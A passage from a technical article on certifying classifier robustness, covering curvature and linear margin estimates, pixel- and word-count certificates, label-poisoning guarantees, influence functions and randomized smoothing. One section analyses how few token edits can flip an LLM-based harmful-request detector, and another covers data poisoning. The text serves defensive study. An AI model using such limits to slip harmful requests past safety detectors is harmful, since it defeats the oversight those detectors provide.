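The linear part of the movement closes the gap exactly, so the outcome depends on whether curvature adds to the movement or subtracts from it. The sign of the curvature at the input matched the outcome in 94.7% of 24,189 cases. Many of the failures may have been near misses, since stopping just short counts as a failure and, on the income data, the actual crossing was on average only 0.10 from the predicted point.

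The errors can also affect some groups more than others. In the reoffending data, the advice worked for 89% of the white defendants and 67% of the Black defendants whom the classifier had rejected. The curvature was favourable for 87% and 66% of them respectively, though Yueksel cautions that the groups also differed in other ways that affect the error.

For a deeper network, ResNet-18, which classified photographs of faces, curvature at the input was a poor predictor of whether the step would reach the boundary. The share of cases in which the step reached the boundary differed by 35 percentage points from the share with favourable curvature. In deep networks, the curvature can change a great deal between the input and the boundary.

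### Interactions between changes

Curvature also describes how separate changes combine. Suppose a spam filter adds little to an email's score for an encrypted attachment, and little for a password in the text, but a lot for both together, since malware often arrives that way. Let x be 1 if the email has the attachment and 0 if not, and let y do the same for the password. The score moves towards the threshold by

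0.5x + 0.5y + 2xy

With a gap of 2, neither change flips the decision alone, but together they move the score by 3 and flip it.

A maximum has the opposite effect. Suppose another filter scores an email by its most suspicious link, and either of two links would move the score by 3. Either link alone is enough to flip the decision, but adding the second after the first doesn't change the score.

| Rule | First change alone | Second change alone | Sum of the two | Both together | Interaction |
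|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5x + 0.5y + 2xy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 × the larger of x and y | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | −3 |

The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. With a gap of 2, adding the separate effects would wrongly predict that the first email's classification does not flip. With a gap of 4, it would wrongly predict that the two links flip the second email's classification.

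If the score is smooth and x and y can change gradually, the interaction equals the integral of the mixed second derivative over the rectangle spanned by the two changes. This derivative measures how fast the slope for one feature changes as the other feature changes. For the first rule, the derivative is 2 everywhere and the rectangle is 1 by 1, so the interaction is 2.

Someone who varies one feature at a time from the starting point will see a straight line each time and may conclude that the score is linear, because the curvature appears only when both features change. *GRIT* (2025), a paper on robustness to shifts in data, points out in a related setting that bounding the second derivatives within separate groups of features isn't enough, because the cross terms between the groups also matter.

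The curvature certificate accounts for interactions. At the starting point, the first rule has a slope of length 0.71, so the linear estimate is 2 / 0.71 = 2.83. Its curvature is at most 2, reached when x and y move together, and the certificate with K = 2 is 1.10. This is the true boundary distance, because moving both features by 0.78, a change of length 1.10, closes the gap.

Because changes can interact, the m/c rule needs a bound on each change's effect that holds after any earlier changes. In the attachment example, using each change's effect on its own, 0.5, would wrongly give a minimum of four changes. The valid bound is 2.5, the effect of the second change after the first. With this bound, we can prove only that a flip takes at least one change, although the true minimum is two.

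Single effects can still give a provable bound on the number of changes needed if all the interactions work in the same direction. If earlier changes can only weaken later ones, as with the maximum, no change adds more to the telescoping sum than its effect on its own. Adding the single effects, largest first, until they total enough to flip the decision then gives a minimum number of changes. If earlier changes can only strengthen later ones, as with the attachment and password, the same number is certainly enough, but fewer may do. If some interactions weaken later changes and others strengthen them, the number is only an estimate. Estimates of how much each training example influences a decision have the same weakness, as the next section explains.

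Weak interactions matter when there are many changes, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of changes. Suppose each change moves the score by 0.01 on its own and every pair adds 0.001. Any two changes together move the score by 0.021 instead of 0.020, a difference that is easy to dismiss. But 100 changes contain 4,950 pairs, so the interactions add 4.95 to the 1.0 from the single effects. Moving the score by 1 therefore takes only 37 changes, compared with 100 if there were no interactions.

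Testing every pair isn't always enough either. If a third feature z is involved and the movement is 3xyz, no single change or pair has any effect, but all three together move the score by 3. Twenty possible changes have about a million combinations, so testing them all soon becomes impractical as the number of changes grows.

### Saturation

A score saturates when it levels off near a limit, so that further changes to the input hardly move it. The activation function tanh, used in many networks, rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. The table shows what happens for different starting values of z when the score is tanh(z) and the threshold is 0.

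| Starting z | Gap | Slope | Linear estimate | Corrected for curvature | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.420 | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.071 | 13.6 | 3.28 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.0013 | 745 | 26.8 | 4 |

At the flat end, the linear estimate makes the decision look almost impossible to flip. Hait proves that as the slope approaches zero, if the curvature steepens it, the linear estimate goes to infinity while the corrected distance stays finite. The corrected distance can still be far too large, as the last row shows, because the curvature increases along the way.

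If only the final output saturates, working with the log-odds instead of the probability avoids the problem, as it did for the spam filter. Saturation inside a network is harder to undo because it affects each unit differently.

The effect of changes can also level off before the score reaches the threshold. Suppose adding an amount t of innocent words lowers a spam score by 2 × (1 − e^(−t/2)). The slope starts at 1, so if the score must fall by 3 to reach the threshold, the linear estimate of the amount needed is 3. But the total fall can never exceed 2, so no amount of innocent text will flip the decision. Hait's index is 3 here, which correctly indicates no crossing.

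Saturation can also improve a certificate. The steepest slope of tanh is 1, which gives a certificate of 0.96 at a starting z of 2. Entesari and colleagues point out that a certificate needs only the slope of the steepest straight line from the starting point to any other point on the curve. From a z of 2, that slope is less than 0.582, because any path towards the threshold crosses some of the flat end. Using it raises the certificate to 1.66, much closer to the true distance of 2.

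### Kinks in ReLU networks

Curvature formulas don't work for ReLU networks, even though these networks are made of linear pieces. The score is a linear function of the input as long as the number entering each unit keeps its sign. When one of these numbers changes sign, its unit switches on or off and the slope can jump. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) uses the word "kink" for a point where the network's output has no single slope.

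Inside a linear piece, the curvature is zero, so Hait's index is also zero, which wrongly suggests that the linear estimate is exact. Suppose the gap is 3 and the slope is 1, but after a distance of 1 a unit switches on and the slope becomes 4. The score reaches the threshold at 1.5, half the linear estimate. If the slope becomes 0 instead, the score never reaches the threshold. No finite curvature bound K covers either case, because the slope jumps at a single point.

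Estimating the curvature from nearby points doesn't solve the problem. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) notes that such an estimate can be nonzero if the points lie on both sides of a kink, even though the true curvature at the input is zero. The estimate then depends on the spacing of the points. For the jump in slope from 1 to 4, points 0.5 apart and centred on the kink give an estimate of 6, and points 0.01 apart give 300.

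Replacing ReLU with a smooth function makes the formulas valid, but they may not be useful, because a closer match to ReLU requires higher peak curvature, which weakens the curvature bound. One such function is softplus, ln(1 + e^(βz)) / β, which bends more sharply as β increases. With β = 10, it differs from ReLU by at most 0.07 and its curvature reaches 2.5. With β = 1,000, it differs by at most 0.0007, but its curvature reaches 250.

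*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proves that the linear estimate is exact if the input reaches the decision boundary before it reaches the edge of its linear piece. This condition is easy to check by dividing the size of the number entering each unit by that number's slope. The smallest result is the distance to the nearest edge. In practice the edge is usually very close. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) gives an average distance roughly inversely proportional to the number of units, so a network with 100,000 units would typically have an edge about a hundred times closer than one with 1,000.

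The linear estimate can stay accurate across many edges if each one changes the slope only slightly. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) followed the scores of ReLU networks along the slope from 200 test inputs and found that the linear estimate was typically accurate, and more so as the networks grew from 938 to 6.4 million parameters. But these inputs lay between the decision boundaries of two similar classifiers, so the distances were short and the result provides little evidence about inputs far from the boundary.

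### Checking whether the linear estimate is usable

One extra evaluation of the classifier is enough to check how accurate the linear estimate is along the slope. We move the input along the slope by the estimated distance and compute the score there. If the estimate is exact, the gap at that point is zero. Any remaining gap comes from curvature or kinks, so the test also works for ReLU networks.

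Yueksel uses the remaining gap to calculate an average curvature over the step. Putting this average into Hait's index gives a simple formula:

u = 4 × remaining gap / original gap

The remaining gap counts as negative if the score has passed the threshold. Multiplying the linear estimate by Hait's factor gives a corrected distance. The linear and corrected distances agree within about 10% only if u is between −0.44 and 0.33, which means the remaining gap is between −11% and 8% of the original. If more than 25% of the original gap remains, the quadratic approximation never reaches the threshold.

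The dose example fails this test. At the linear estimate of 1.455, the probability is 0.137, which overshoots the threshold by 71% of the original gap. The corrected distance is 0.98. This is closer to the true distance of 1.0035 than the 1.053 obtained from the curvature at the starting point, because the extra evaluation reflects the whole step. Yueksel proves that if the step is short and the curvature changes slowly, no other choice of a single extra evaluation makes the error shrink faster as the step gets shorter.

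If the extra evaluation crosses the threshold, it is a successful attack, so the boundary is no farther away than the linear estimate. If it doesn't cross, a smaller change in another direction may still flip the decision. Suppose three features x, y and z start at zero, the gap is 3 and the score changes by x + 4yz. The slope points along x, and the score is linear in that direction, so the test finds no error in the linear estimate of 3. But changing mainly y and z flips the decision at a distance of 1.20.

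The test therefore has to include other directions. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measures the largest difference between the training loss and its linear prediction over all changes up to a given size, and we can apply the same measure to the score. In the last example, this difference is 2 for changes of size up to 1. The linear part adds at most 1, so no change smaller than 1 can close the gap of 3. The curvature certificate, with K = 4, gives the same bound.

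For a neural network, a search can find large differences but can't prove that it has found the largest. A large difference is enough to reject the linear estimate. Finding only small ones makes the estimate more credible, but certifying it requires a proven upper bound on the difference.

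## Counting changed pixels, words and training labels

Some changes come in whole units, such as a pixel, a word or a training label. Even one such change can be large, as when a pixel goes from black to white or a word is replaced by its opposite. Bounds on slope and curvature are usually too loose over such distances, so it is more useful to express tolerance as a count, such as five pixels. For a linear score, the sorted sum gives this count exactly. For other classifiers, researchers either bound the model above and below with linear functions and apply the sorted sum to those, or build the classifier so that each change has only a limited effect.

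### Trillions of pixel sets

A 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels, and there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five of them. A program that checked a million sets per second would need four weeks for a single image, and a sixth pixel would make that 130 times longer. Each set also needs more than one run of the network, because the five pixels can take any brightness.

Linear bound propagation covers all the sets at once. It works through a ReLU network in four steps:

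1. Find the range of each unit in the first layer. The number entering a unit is a weighted sum of the pixels, so each pixel has a largest possible reduction and a largest possible increase, which it reaches at one end of its allowed range. If at most t pixels change, the lowest possible value is the current value minus the t largest reductions. The highest is the current value plus the t largest increases.
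2. Enclose each unit between two lines. A ReLU is already linear if its range lies entirely above or entirely below zero. If the range includes zero, one line stays above the ReLU across the range and another stays below it.
3. Substitute these lines into the next layer. Each unit there now lies between two linear functions of the pixels, and the sums from step 1 give its range. Repeat for the remaining layers.
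4. Treat the winner's lead over each rival in the same way. This gives a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the true lead. Take its value at the original image and subtract its t largest pixel contributions. If the result is positive for every rival, no t pixels can flip the decision.

In a colour image, a pixel counts as one change even if all three of its colour values change, and its contribution is the sum of the contributions from those three values.

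Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, give an example of an image with three pixels, whose values are −0.3, 0 and 0.65. Each pixel can take any value between −1 and 1, and an attacker may change two of them. One unit weights the pixels by 2, −3 and 7 and adds the results, so its input is 3.95. Changing each pixel alone can lower this input by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55, respectively. The two largest reductions add up to 14.55, so the lowest possible input is −10.6.

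| What the method subtracts | Lowest value of this unit | Does it prove that the network's output stays above zero? |
|---|---|---|
| The two largest reductions | −10.6 | Yes, the output is at least 0.05 |
| All three reductions | −12 | No, the bound on the output is −1 |
| Twice the largest reduction | −19.15 | No |

A narrower range also brings the lines in step 2 closer to the ReLU. With two changed pixels, the unit's range runs from −10.6 to 9.55, and the upper line is 5.0 above the ReLU at an input of zero. With all three pixels free to change, the range runs from −12 to 12, and the gap at zero is 6.0. Errors like these build up from layer to layer.

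### Why the sorted sum is the tightest linear bound

Most bound propagation methods assume that the set of permitted images is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line between any two of its members. The set of images with at most t changed pixels is not convex. For example, suppose t = 1, and one image differs from the original only in its first pixel and another only in its second. Both are in the set, but the image halfway between them differs in both pixels, so it is outside the set.

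A natural remedy is to use the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the permitted images. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen describe it exactly. Each pixel's change is measured as a fraction of the distance to the end of its range, so a pixel that moves all the way counts as 1. The hull consists of all images whose pixels stay in range and whose fractions add up to at most t.

A linear function has the same minimum over the hull as over the original set. Subtracting the t largest contributions gives exactly that minimum, and a permitted image attains it, so no valid lower bound could be higher.

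Both conditions that define the hull matter. In an image with many pixels, dropping the requirement that pixels stay in range barely increases the hull's volume, but it changes the bound to t times the largest contribution, which is the m/c rule again. In Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's tests, this bound was less effective for more than four changed pixels than letting every pixel under consideration change.

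The sorted sum removes the error due to the shape of the set, but the lines that replace the ReLUs still introduce error. That error is often so large that the method cannot certify an image against even one changed pixel. On a fully connected digit classifier, the method certified 94 of the 97 images that an exact verifier had shown to withstand any one-pixel change. On four convolutional digit classifiers, it certified 57 of 93, 43 of 94, 36 of 95 and none of 94. On three classifiers of clothing and small photographs, it certified none.

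### Splitting the problem

Verifiers therefore split the problem into smaller ones with tighter bounds. CoVerD, an exact verifier, chooses sets of pixels so that every group of t pixels lies inside at least one set. For example, the sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain all six pairs of pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8, so three checks replace six. If a check fails, CoVerD splits that set into smaller ones.

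Larger sets greatly reduce the work because fewer are needed. Covering every group of five pixels in a 784-pixel image takes at least 1.15 million sets of 50 pixels, but possibly as few as about 32,000 sets of 100. CoVerD originally computed a bound for each set by letting all its pixels change. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen instead summed only the t largest contributions, a bound that succeeds on larger sets. On CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, this made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times faster, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

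*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) added another way to split the problem. Its program can start with the whole problem and, if the bound fails, divide it into 784 cases, one for each pixel that might be among the five. Proving the case for one pixel covers all of the about 15.5 billion sets that contain it. The program splits only the failed cases further, by specifying a second changed pixel, then a third.

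Naming a pixel tightens the bound because that pixel takes up one of the five places, even if its effect is small. Suppose the seven effects are the same as in the earlier example (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2), but the gap is 3.15. The five largest add up to 3.2, which exceeds the gap, so the bound on the whole problem fails. Any five that include the 0.3 or the 0.2 add up to at most 3.1, so the bound succeeds when either of those pixels is named.

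FocusBranch can also use covering sets as CoVerD does, or combine the two approaches by requiring a chosen set to contain at least a certain number of the changed pixels. It first tests a sample of cases to estimate how often each kind succeeds and how long it takes, then picks the plan with the shortest expected time. If it has named all five pixels and the bound still fails, an exact solver decides the case.

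| Networks | Candidate images certified at 5 pixels by FocusBranch | By CoVerD with the sorted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 87.2% | 42.5% |
| Convolutional | 85.9% | 61.4% |

Both programs had 30 minutes per image. FocusBranch's successful proofs averaged 75 seconds for the fully connected networks and 151 seconds for the convolutional ones. On the convolutional networks, its advantage seems to come mainly from processing many cases at once, because a technical obstacle there prevents it from naming pixels one by one.

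The percentages exclude images that the networks misclassified and those whose classification an attack had already flipped by changing five or fewer pixels. The eleven networks in this comparison correctly classified 1,058 test images in total. Attacks flipped 318 of them, FocusBranch certified 641, and 99 remained undecided. Between 61% and 70% of the correctly classified images therefore withstand every change to five or fewer pixels.

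FocusBranch certified 57% of the candidates at six pixels. The eleven networks are small, with between 384 and 4,504 units. Deng and colleagues tested a network with 34,688 units, but only at three pixels.

### Certified word counts

An attacker who edits text may be allowed to replace a word with any other in the vocabulary, or only with words of similar meaning. *S-GBT* (2026) certifies decisions under the second rule. Every word in the sentence may change, but only to one of its nearest neighbours in a space that places similar words close together. With eight neighbours per word, a sentence of 20 words has about 10¹⁹ variants. Such a certificate holds however many words change, provided every replacement is one of these neighbours.

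The other rule allows a few words to change to anything. Bound propagation is too loose and slow for large language models, so most certificates of this kind rely on randomized smoothing, which the next section explains. The classifier labels many copies of the text, each with random words deleted or hidden, and the most frequent label is the output.

The certified count comes from a short argument. Suppose each word is missing from a copy with probability q, independently of the others, and an attacker replaces r words. All r of them are missing from a share qʳ of the copies. Those copies could have come from either text, so the classifier labels them the same way. Only the other copies can change their votes. If the winning label had a share p of the votes, its share after the attack is at least

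p − (1 − qʳ)

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) applies this bound to deletions and shows that it also holds for r edits of mixed kinds, including insertions and deletions.

Suppose there are two classes, the winner has 98% of the votes, and each copy lacks 90% of the words. After six replacements, the winner still has at least 51.1% of the votes. After seven, the bound falls to 45.8%, which is below half, so the certified count is six. One replacement can change the share by at most 0.1, so the m/c rule would guarantee only four. The formula gives more because several replaced words can fall in the same copy, which still has only one vote to change.

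Even a unanimous vote would give a count of only six at this deletion rate. Deleting 95% of the words would raise that maximum to 13, but the classifier would see only one word in twenty. Long texts can lose a larger share of their words before accuracy suffers, so Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) made the deletion rate depend on the length of the text in *AdaptDel*. Because an edit can change the length, and therefore the rate, they also proved new bounds.

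They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This corresponds to only roughly five replaced words, since a 200-word text with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10³³ variants with exactly five words replaced.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, report counts of changed words for ChatGPT-3.5. Their method uses a language model to shorten each text to its most important words, then makes copies that vary those words with synonyms. It counts the classifier's votes only on copies whose meanings cluster together.

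| Task | Average count with CluCERT | Average count with plain masking |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 1.58 | 1.24 |
| News topics (AG News) | 3.51 | 2.78 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 1.16 | 0.80 |

The counts apply to the shortened text. The proof doesn't cover edits to the original that change which words the shortening step keeps. It also assumes that every copy votes, but CluCERT discards copies outside the largest cluster. The CluCERT column is therefore better read as an estimate than as a certificate for the original text.

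### The few words that carry the meaning

Wang and colleagues suggest that film reviews have low counts because they are short and depend on a few emotional words. Replacing those words changes what the review means, so a good classifier should change its decision, and a larger tolerance would be a fault.

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) use this to derive an upper limit on the tolerance of safety detectors, which are language models instructed to recognise harmful requests. Let K be the smallest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that must be removed to take away the harmful meaning. A detector that always judges the meaning correctly must change its decision after those K changes, so its tolerance is at most K − 1. If a request is harmful only because it combines a certain action with a certain target, K is 2 and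 the tolerance is at most 1.

This limit doesn't apply to a detector that makes mistakes, such as one that flags every text.

On 50 harmful requests, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified tolerance of 2.02 tokens. The researchers' own annotations gave an average limit of 2.12. The figures are close in large part because the decision threshold was very low. The detector flagged a request if the average score of its random copies was at least 0.000046 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues chose this threshold using harmless prompts but did not measure its false alarm rate on a separate sample. When they recalculated a representative set of results with a threshold of 0.1, the average tolerance fell to zero.

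This follows from the formula for missing words, because each token was hidden or replaced with a probability of only 0.1. For hidden tokens, the formula guarantees only that a perfect score of 1 will stay above 0.1 after one change, 0.01 after two and 0.0001 after four. A fifth change lowers the guarantee to 0.00001, which is below even the very low threshold, so no request could have a certified tolerance above four.

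Random noise imposes a further limit. If the noise alters each token with probability β, a fraction βᴷ of the copies lose all K essential tokens, and a detector that judges meaning correctly would score those copies zero. The average score is therefore at most 1 − βᴷ, which limits the certificate. Chen and colleagues measured both limits by repeating each request several times, so that an attacker would have to remove the meaning from every repetition. They used a detector based on Llama-3-8B and set β to 0.25.

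| Times the request appears | Limit set by meaning | Limit set by noise | Certified tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.10 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 5.24 | 4.54 | 3.26 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 6.16 | 5.34 |
| 5 | 14.60 | 7.96 | 6.62 |

Meaning and noise allow almost the same tolerance when the text contains one copy of the request, but with five copies, noise allows little more than half as much as meaning does. The noise affects important and unimportant tokens equally often, and a method that spared the important ones would need a different proof. Repeated requests are also artificial long texts, so the table doesn't show how the tolerance grows in ordinary documents.

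### One altered example, one vote

Someone who can alter the training data can flip decisions without touching the input. This is hard to analyse because, after retraining, one altered example can affect every weight in a network. A simple design limits the damage by splitting the training data into separate parts, training one classifier on each part and letting the classifiers vote. An altered example belongs to only one part, so it can change at most one vote, whatever else the attacker has altered.

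Suppose 100 classifiers vote 70 to 30. Moving one vote from the winner to the rival shrinks the gap of 40 by 2.

| Altered examples | Worst possible vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 to 30 | Holds |
| 19 | 51 to 49 | Holds |
| 20 | 50 to 50 | Depends on the rule for ties |
| 21 | 49 to 51 | Can flip |

Nineteen alterations are always safe. The twentieth can produce a tie, so the decision is guaranteed to survive it only if the original winner wins ties. In general, to find the certified number of alterations, we subtract 1 from the gap in votes if the rival wins ties, then halve the gap and round down. With several classes, we calculate this for each rival and take the smallest result.

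The split must not depend on anything the attacker can alter. If the program sorted examples by label before dividing them, one false label could shift many other examples into different parts. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard version that guards against false labels by sorting the examples without using the labels. This version can also learn features from all the images, without their labels, before training the separate classifiers.

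### Exact counts of label flips

The vote rule makes the worst-case assumption that a single false label is enough to change a classifier's vote. In practice it may take several. If each of the 70 classifiers on the winning side needs three false labels to change its vote, a tie takes 60 false labels, and the certified number rises from 19 to 59.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues use this extra information. For each classifier and each class, they calculate how many labels an attacker must flip to make the classifier vote for that class. They then find the combination of votes that changes the overall result with the fewest flips. This is a version of the knapsack problem, but the numbers here are small enough for a program to solve it quickly. They also prove that it is enough to find the fewest flips that put any rival ahead of the original winner, because if a third class gets ahead in the meantime,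 making that class win takes even fewer flips.

The harder step is to count the flips for a single neural network. Extremely wide networks make this possible because, after training, they behave like kernel methods, which score a new input by its similarity to each training example. With two classes, the score has the form

y₁Q₁ + y₂Q₂ + … + yₙQₙ

where each label y is 1 or −1 and each Q is the similarity between the new input and one training example, as determined by the network's design. Normally the training examples also have weights, and flipping one label changes the weights of others. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that under strong enough regularization all the weights are equal, whatever the labels are. Flipping a label then changes the score by exactly twice that example's similarity, so the effects add and the sorted sum gives the exact answer.

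For example, suppose four training examples with label 1 have similarities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and two with label −1 have similarities of 0.2 each. The score is 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4. Flipping the first label lowers the score to 0.2, and flipping the second lowers it to −0.8, so changing the decision takes two flips. Flipping either −1 label would raise the score.

The same calculation works for a wide network trained by regularized regression. The weights differ between examples, but they depend only on the inputs, not the labels. In both cases, the model's output is linear in the labels, even though it is non-linear in the inputs.

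The table shows the results for regression. The last column is the number of flipped labels that half of the correctly classified test images are certain to withstand.

| Test images | Parts | Certified label flips |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 173 |
| MNIST digits | 12 | 356 |
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 82 |

Under the simple vote rule, more parts allow larger guarantees, because the certified number can't exceed half the number of classifiers. If we also count how many flips each classifier withstands, fewer parts can be better, because each classifier learns from more examples. This advantage depends on strong regularization, and with very weak regularization, more parts gave larger guarantees.

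A single network trained on all the CIFAR-10 data kept some certified accuracy with up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. An ensemble of 1,000 classifiers under the vote rule could guarantee its decision against at most 500 flipped labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also found in several other comparisons that one model had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of models of the same kind.

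These counts are exact only for infinitely wide networks. If a real network's narrowest layer has width w, its output very likely differs from the infinitely wide network's by at most an amount proportional to ln(w)/√w, which shrinks slowly as w grows. The certificates cover only false labels, not altered images, and they assume that the features learned without labels are trustworthy. For CIFAR-10, the network on top of those features had one hidden layer and no non-linear activation.

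### Adding up the influence of training examples

Analysts often want to know how an ordinary network's result would change without certain training examples. Retraining without them gives the answer but takes a lot of compute. Influence functions estimate it from the trained model alone.

The estimate first approximates how far the model's parameters would move if a training example were removed, using the slope of that example's loss and the curvature of the total training loss. It then multiplies this movement by the slope of the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test image. Both steps are linear estimates of the kind covered earlier.

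For a group of examples, the usual method adds up the individual estimates. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) explains that it can do so because it uses the same curvature for every member. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) stress in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this additivity comes from the approximation, not from retraining.

Summing the effects of removing individual training examples can underestimate the effect of removing them together, most clearly when the examples are near-duplicates. Suppose a spam filter has learned a rule from two identical emails. Removing either email leaves the rule in place, so the separate effects sum to zero, but removing both eliminates the rule and may flip a decision. When we add two duplicates, the sum can overestimate their joint effect, because each may look useful on its own but the second contributes little once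 the first is there.

Heo and colleagues correct part of this error by including the curvature of the quantity of interest. Suppose removing any one of ten similar examples moves a parameter by 0.1, and the test loss has slope 1 and curvature 4 in that direction. The usual sum predicts that removing all ten raises the loss by 1.0. The parameter moves by 1.0 in total, so the curvature adds ½ × 4 × 1.0² = 2.0, and the corrected estimate is 3.0. If five of the removals moved the parameter in the opposite direction, the slope and curvature terms would both be zero.

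The correction is a sum over pairs of examples. For a two-class classifier, Heo and colleagues show that the sign of each pair's term depends on the labels. Two similar examples with the same label are redundant, so adding both helps less than the sum of their separate effects predicts, while two with different labels help more because they fix the position of the boundary between them. The method still adds up the parameter movements, so it can't fully account for the two identical emails.

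They compared the estimates with actual retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network. The corrected estimate ranked groups more accurately than the plain sum in all six. They also used the estimates to choose training examples for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. Picking the examples with the highest individual influence did worse than picking at random, since the top examples tend to resemble one another. Picking examples with the corrected estimate gave the best results on five of seven tasks.

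Simple sums can work well for groups chosen at random. *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) tested them on networks that classify the nodes of a graph. It removed 100 random groups of nodes at each of several group sizes. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss stayed above 0.75 for groups of up to 200 nodes.

That result provides only limited support for a tolerance. A random group is less likely to consist of near-duplicates than a group an attacker picks for its effect. Correlation also ignores scale. If every prediction were half the true effect, the correlation would be perfect, but the estimated number of removals needed to flip a decision would be twice the true number.

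Influence estimates are more useful in an attack, to pick out a group of examples and test it by retraining without them.

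## Calibrating a tolerance on data and checking it

The certificates so far rest on bounds that hold for every permitted change, but these bounds are often too loose to be useful for large networks. Two other methods measure how a classifier responds to random or mild changes, and use the measurements to give a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for a modified version of the classifier against every change up to a certain size. The conformal no-flip rule works with the original classifier, but its guarantee covers only the kinds of change in its sample.

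### Voting over noisy copies

For images, smoothing usually adds Gaussian noise to copies of the input instead of deleting or hiding words. The noise shifts each entry of a copy by an independent amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The original network, called the base classifier, labels many such copies, and the smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the largest l2 radius that the vote shares can guarantee. With two classes and a share p for the winner, it is

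σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, that has a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for a share of 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99. If σ is 0.5 and the winner has 90% of the votes, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst case, the base classifier whose winner would lose votes fastest. Changing the input by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Among base classifiers that give the winner 90% of the votes before the shift, the winner loses the most votes when the boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. The shift then lowers the winner's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ turns a point on the bell curve back into a share. In the example, the share falls at worst to 75% for a change of size 0.3 and to 50% for one of size 0.64. This worst case is consistent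 with the observed votes, so the votes alone can't justify a larger radius.

The formula again divides a gap by a slope limit. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses Φ⁻¹(p) as the score and notes that its slope never exceeds 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. Smoothing therefore gives a Lipschitz constant without any analysis of the network's layers. With σ = 0.5, the slope limit L is 2, so a gap m of 1.28 gives a tolerance m/L of 0.64.

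Levine and colleagues also asked whether knowing the slope at the input would help, as it does with a curvature bound. In the most favourable case, where the slope is zero, the radius in the example rises from 0.64 to just under 0.82. They prove that no larger certificate can follow from the vote share and the slope's size. Estimating the slope takes many more copies when the input has many entries.

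With several classes, the radius is half of σ × (Φ⁻¹(winner's share) − Φ⁻¹(runner-up's share)). If the winner has 70% of the votes, the runner-up has 10%, and σ is 0.5, the radius is 0.45. Assigning all the other votes to the runner-up lowers the radius to 0.26 but requires estimating only the winner's share.

### Counting the votes

The true vote share of a neural network is unknown, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winner, then count its votes on 100,000 new copies. From this count they calculate a lower limit on the share, which holds with 99.9% probability, and put that limit into the formula. If the limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

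The table shows the resulting radii for σ = 0.5.

| Copies counted | Radius if 90% agree | Radius if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 1.91 |

Even a unanimous vote gives only a limited radius, because a finite sample can't rule out rare disagreement. Each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds less to the radius than the one before.

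Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Deciding without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

| Radius | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

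At a radius of 1, smoothing's certified accuracy of 37% is well above the 22.4% that LipNeXt reached seven years later. The comparison favours smoothing in some ways, because it ignores that LipNeXt needs one evaluation per image instead of 100,000 and that its guarantee involves no sampling. Cohen and colleagues also tested only 500 ImageNet images.

The 0.1% chance of error applies to each image separately. Among 10,000 certified images, up to ten certificates could be wrong on average.

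### The certificate belongs to the smoothed classifier

A smoothing certificate gives no information about how easily the base classifier's own decision flips. For example, a base classifier might label every image "cat" except those in a tiny region around one photograph, which it labels "dog". Almost no noisy copies of that photograph fall inside the region, so the smoothed classifier labels it "cat" with a very large certified radius. The base classifier labels it "dog", and a tiny change to the photograph flips that decision.

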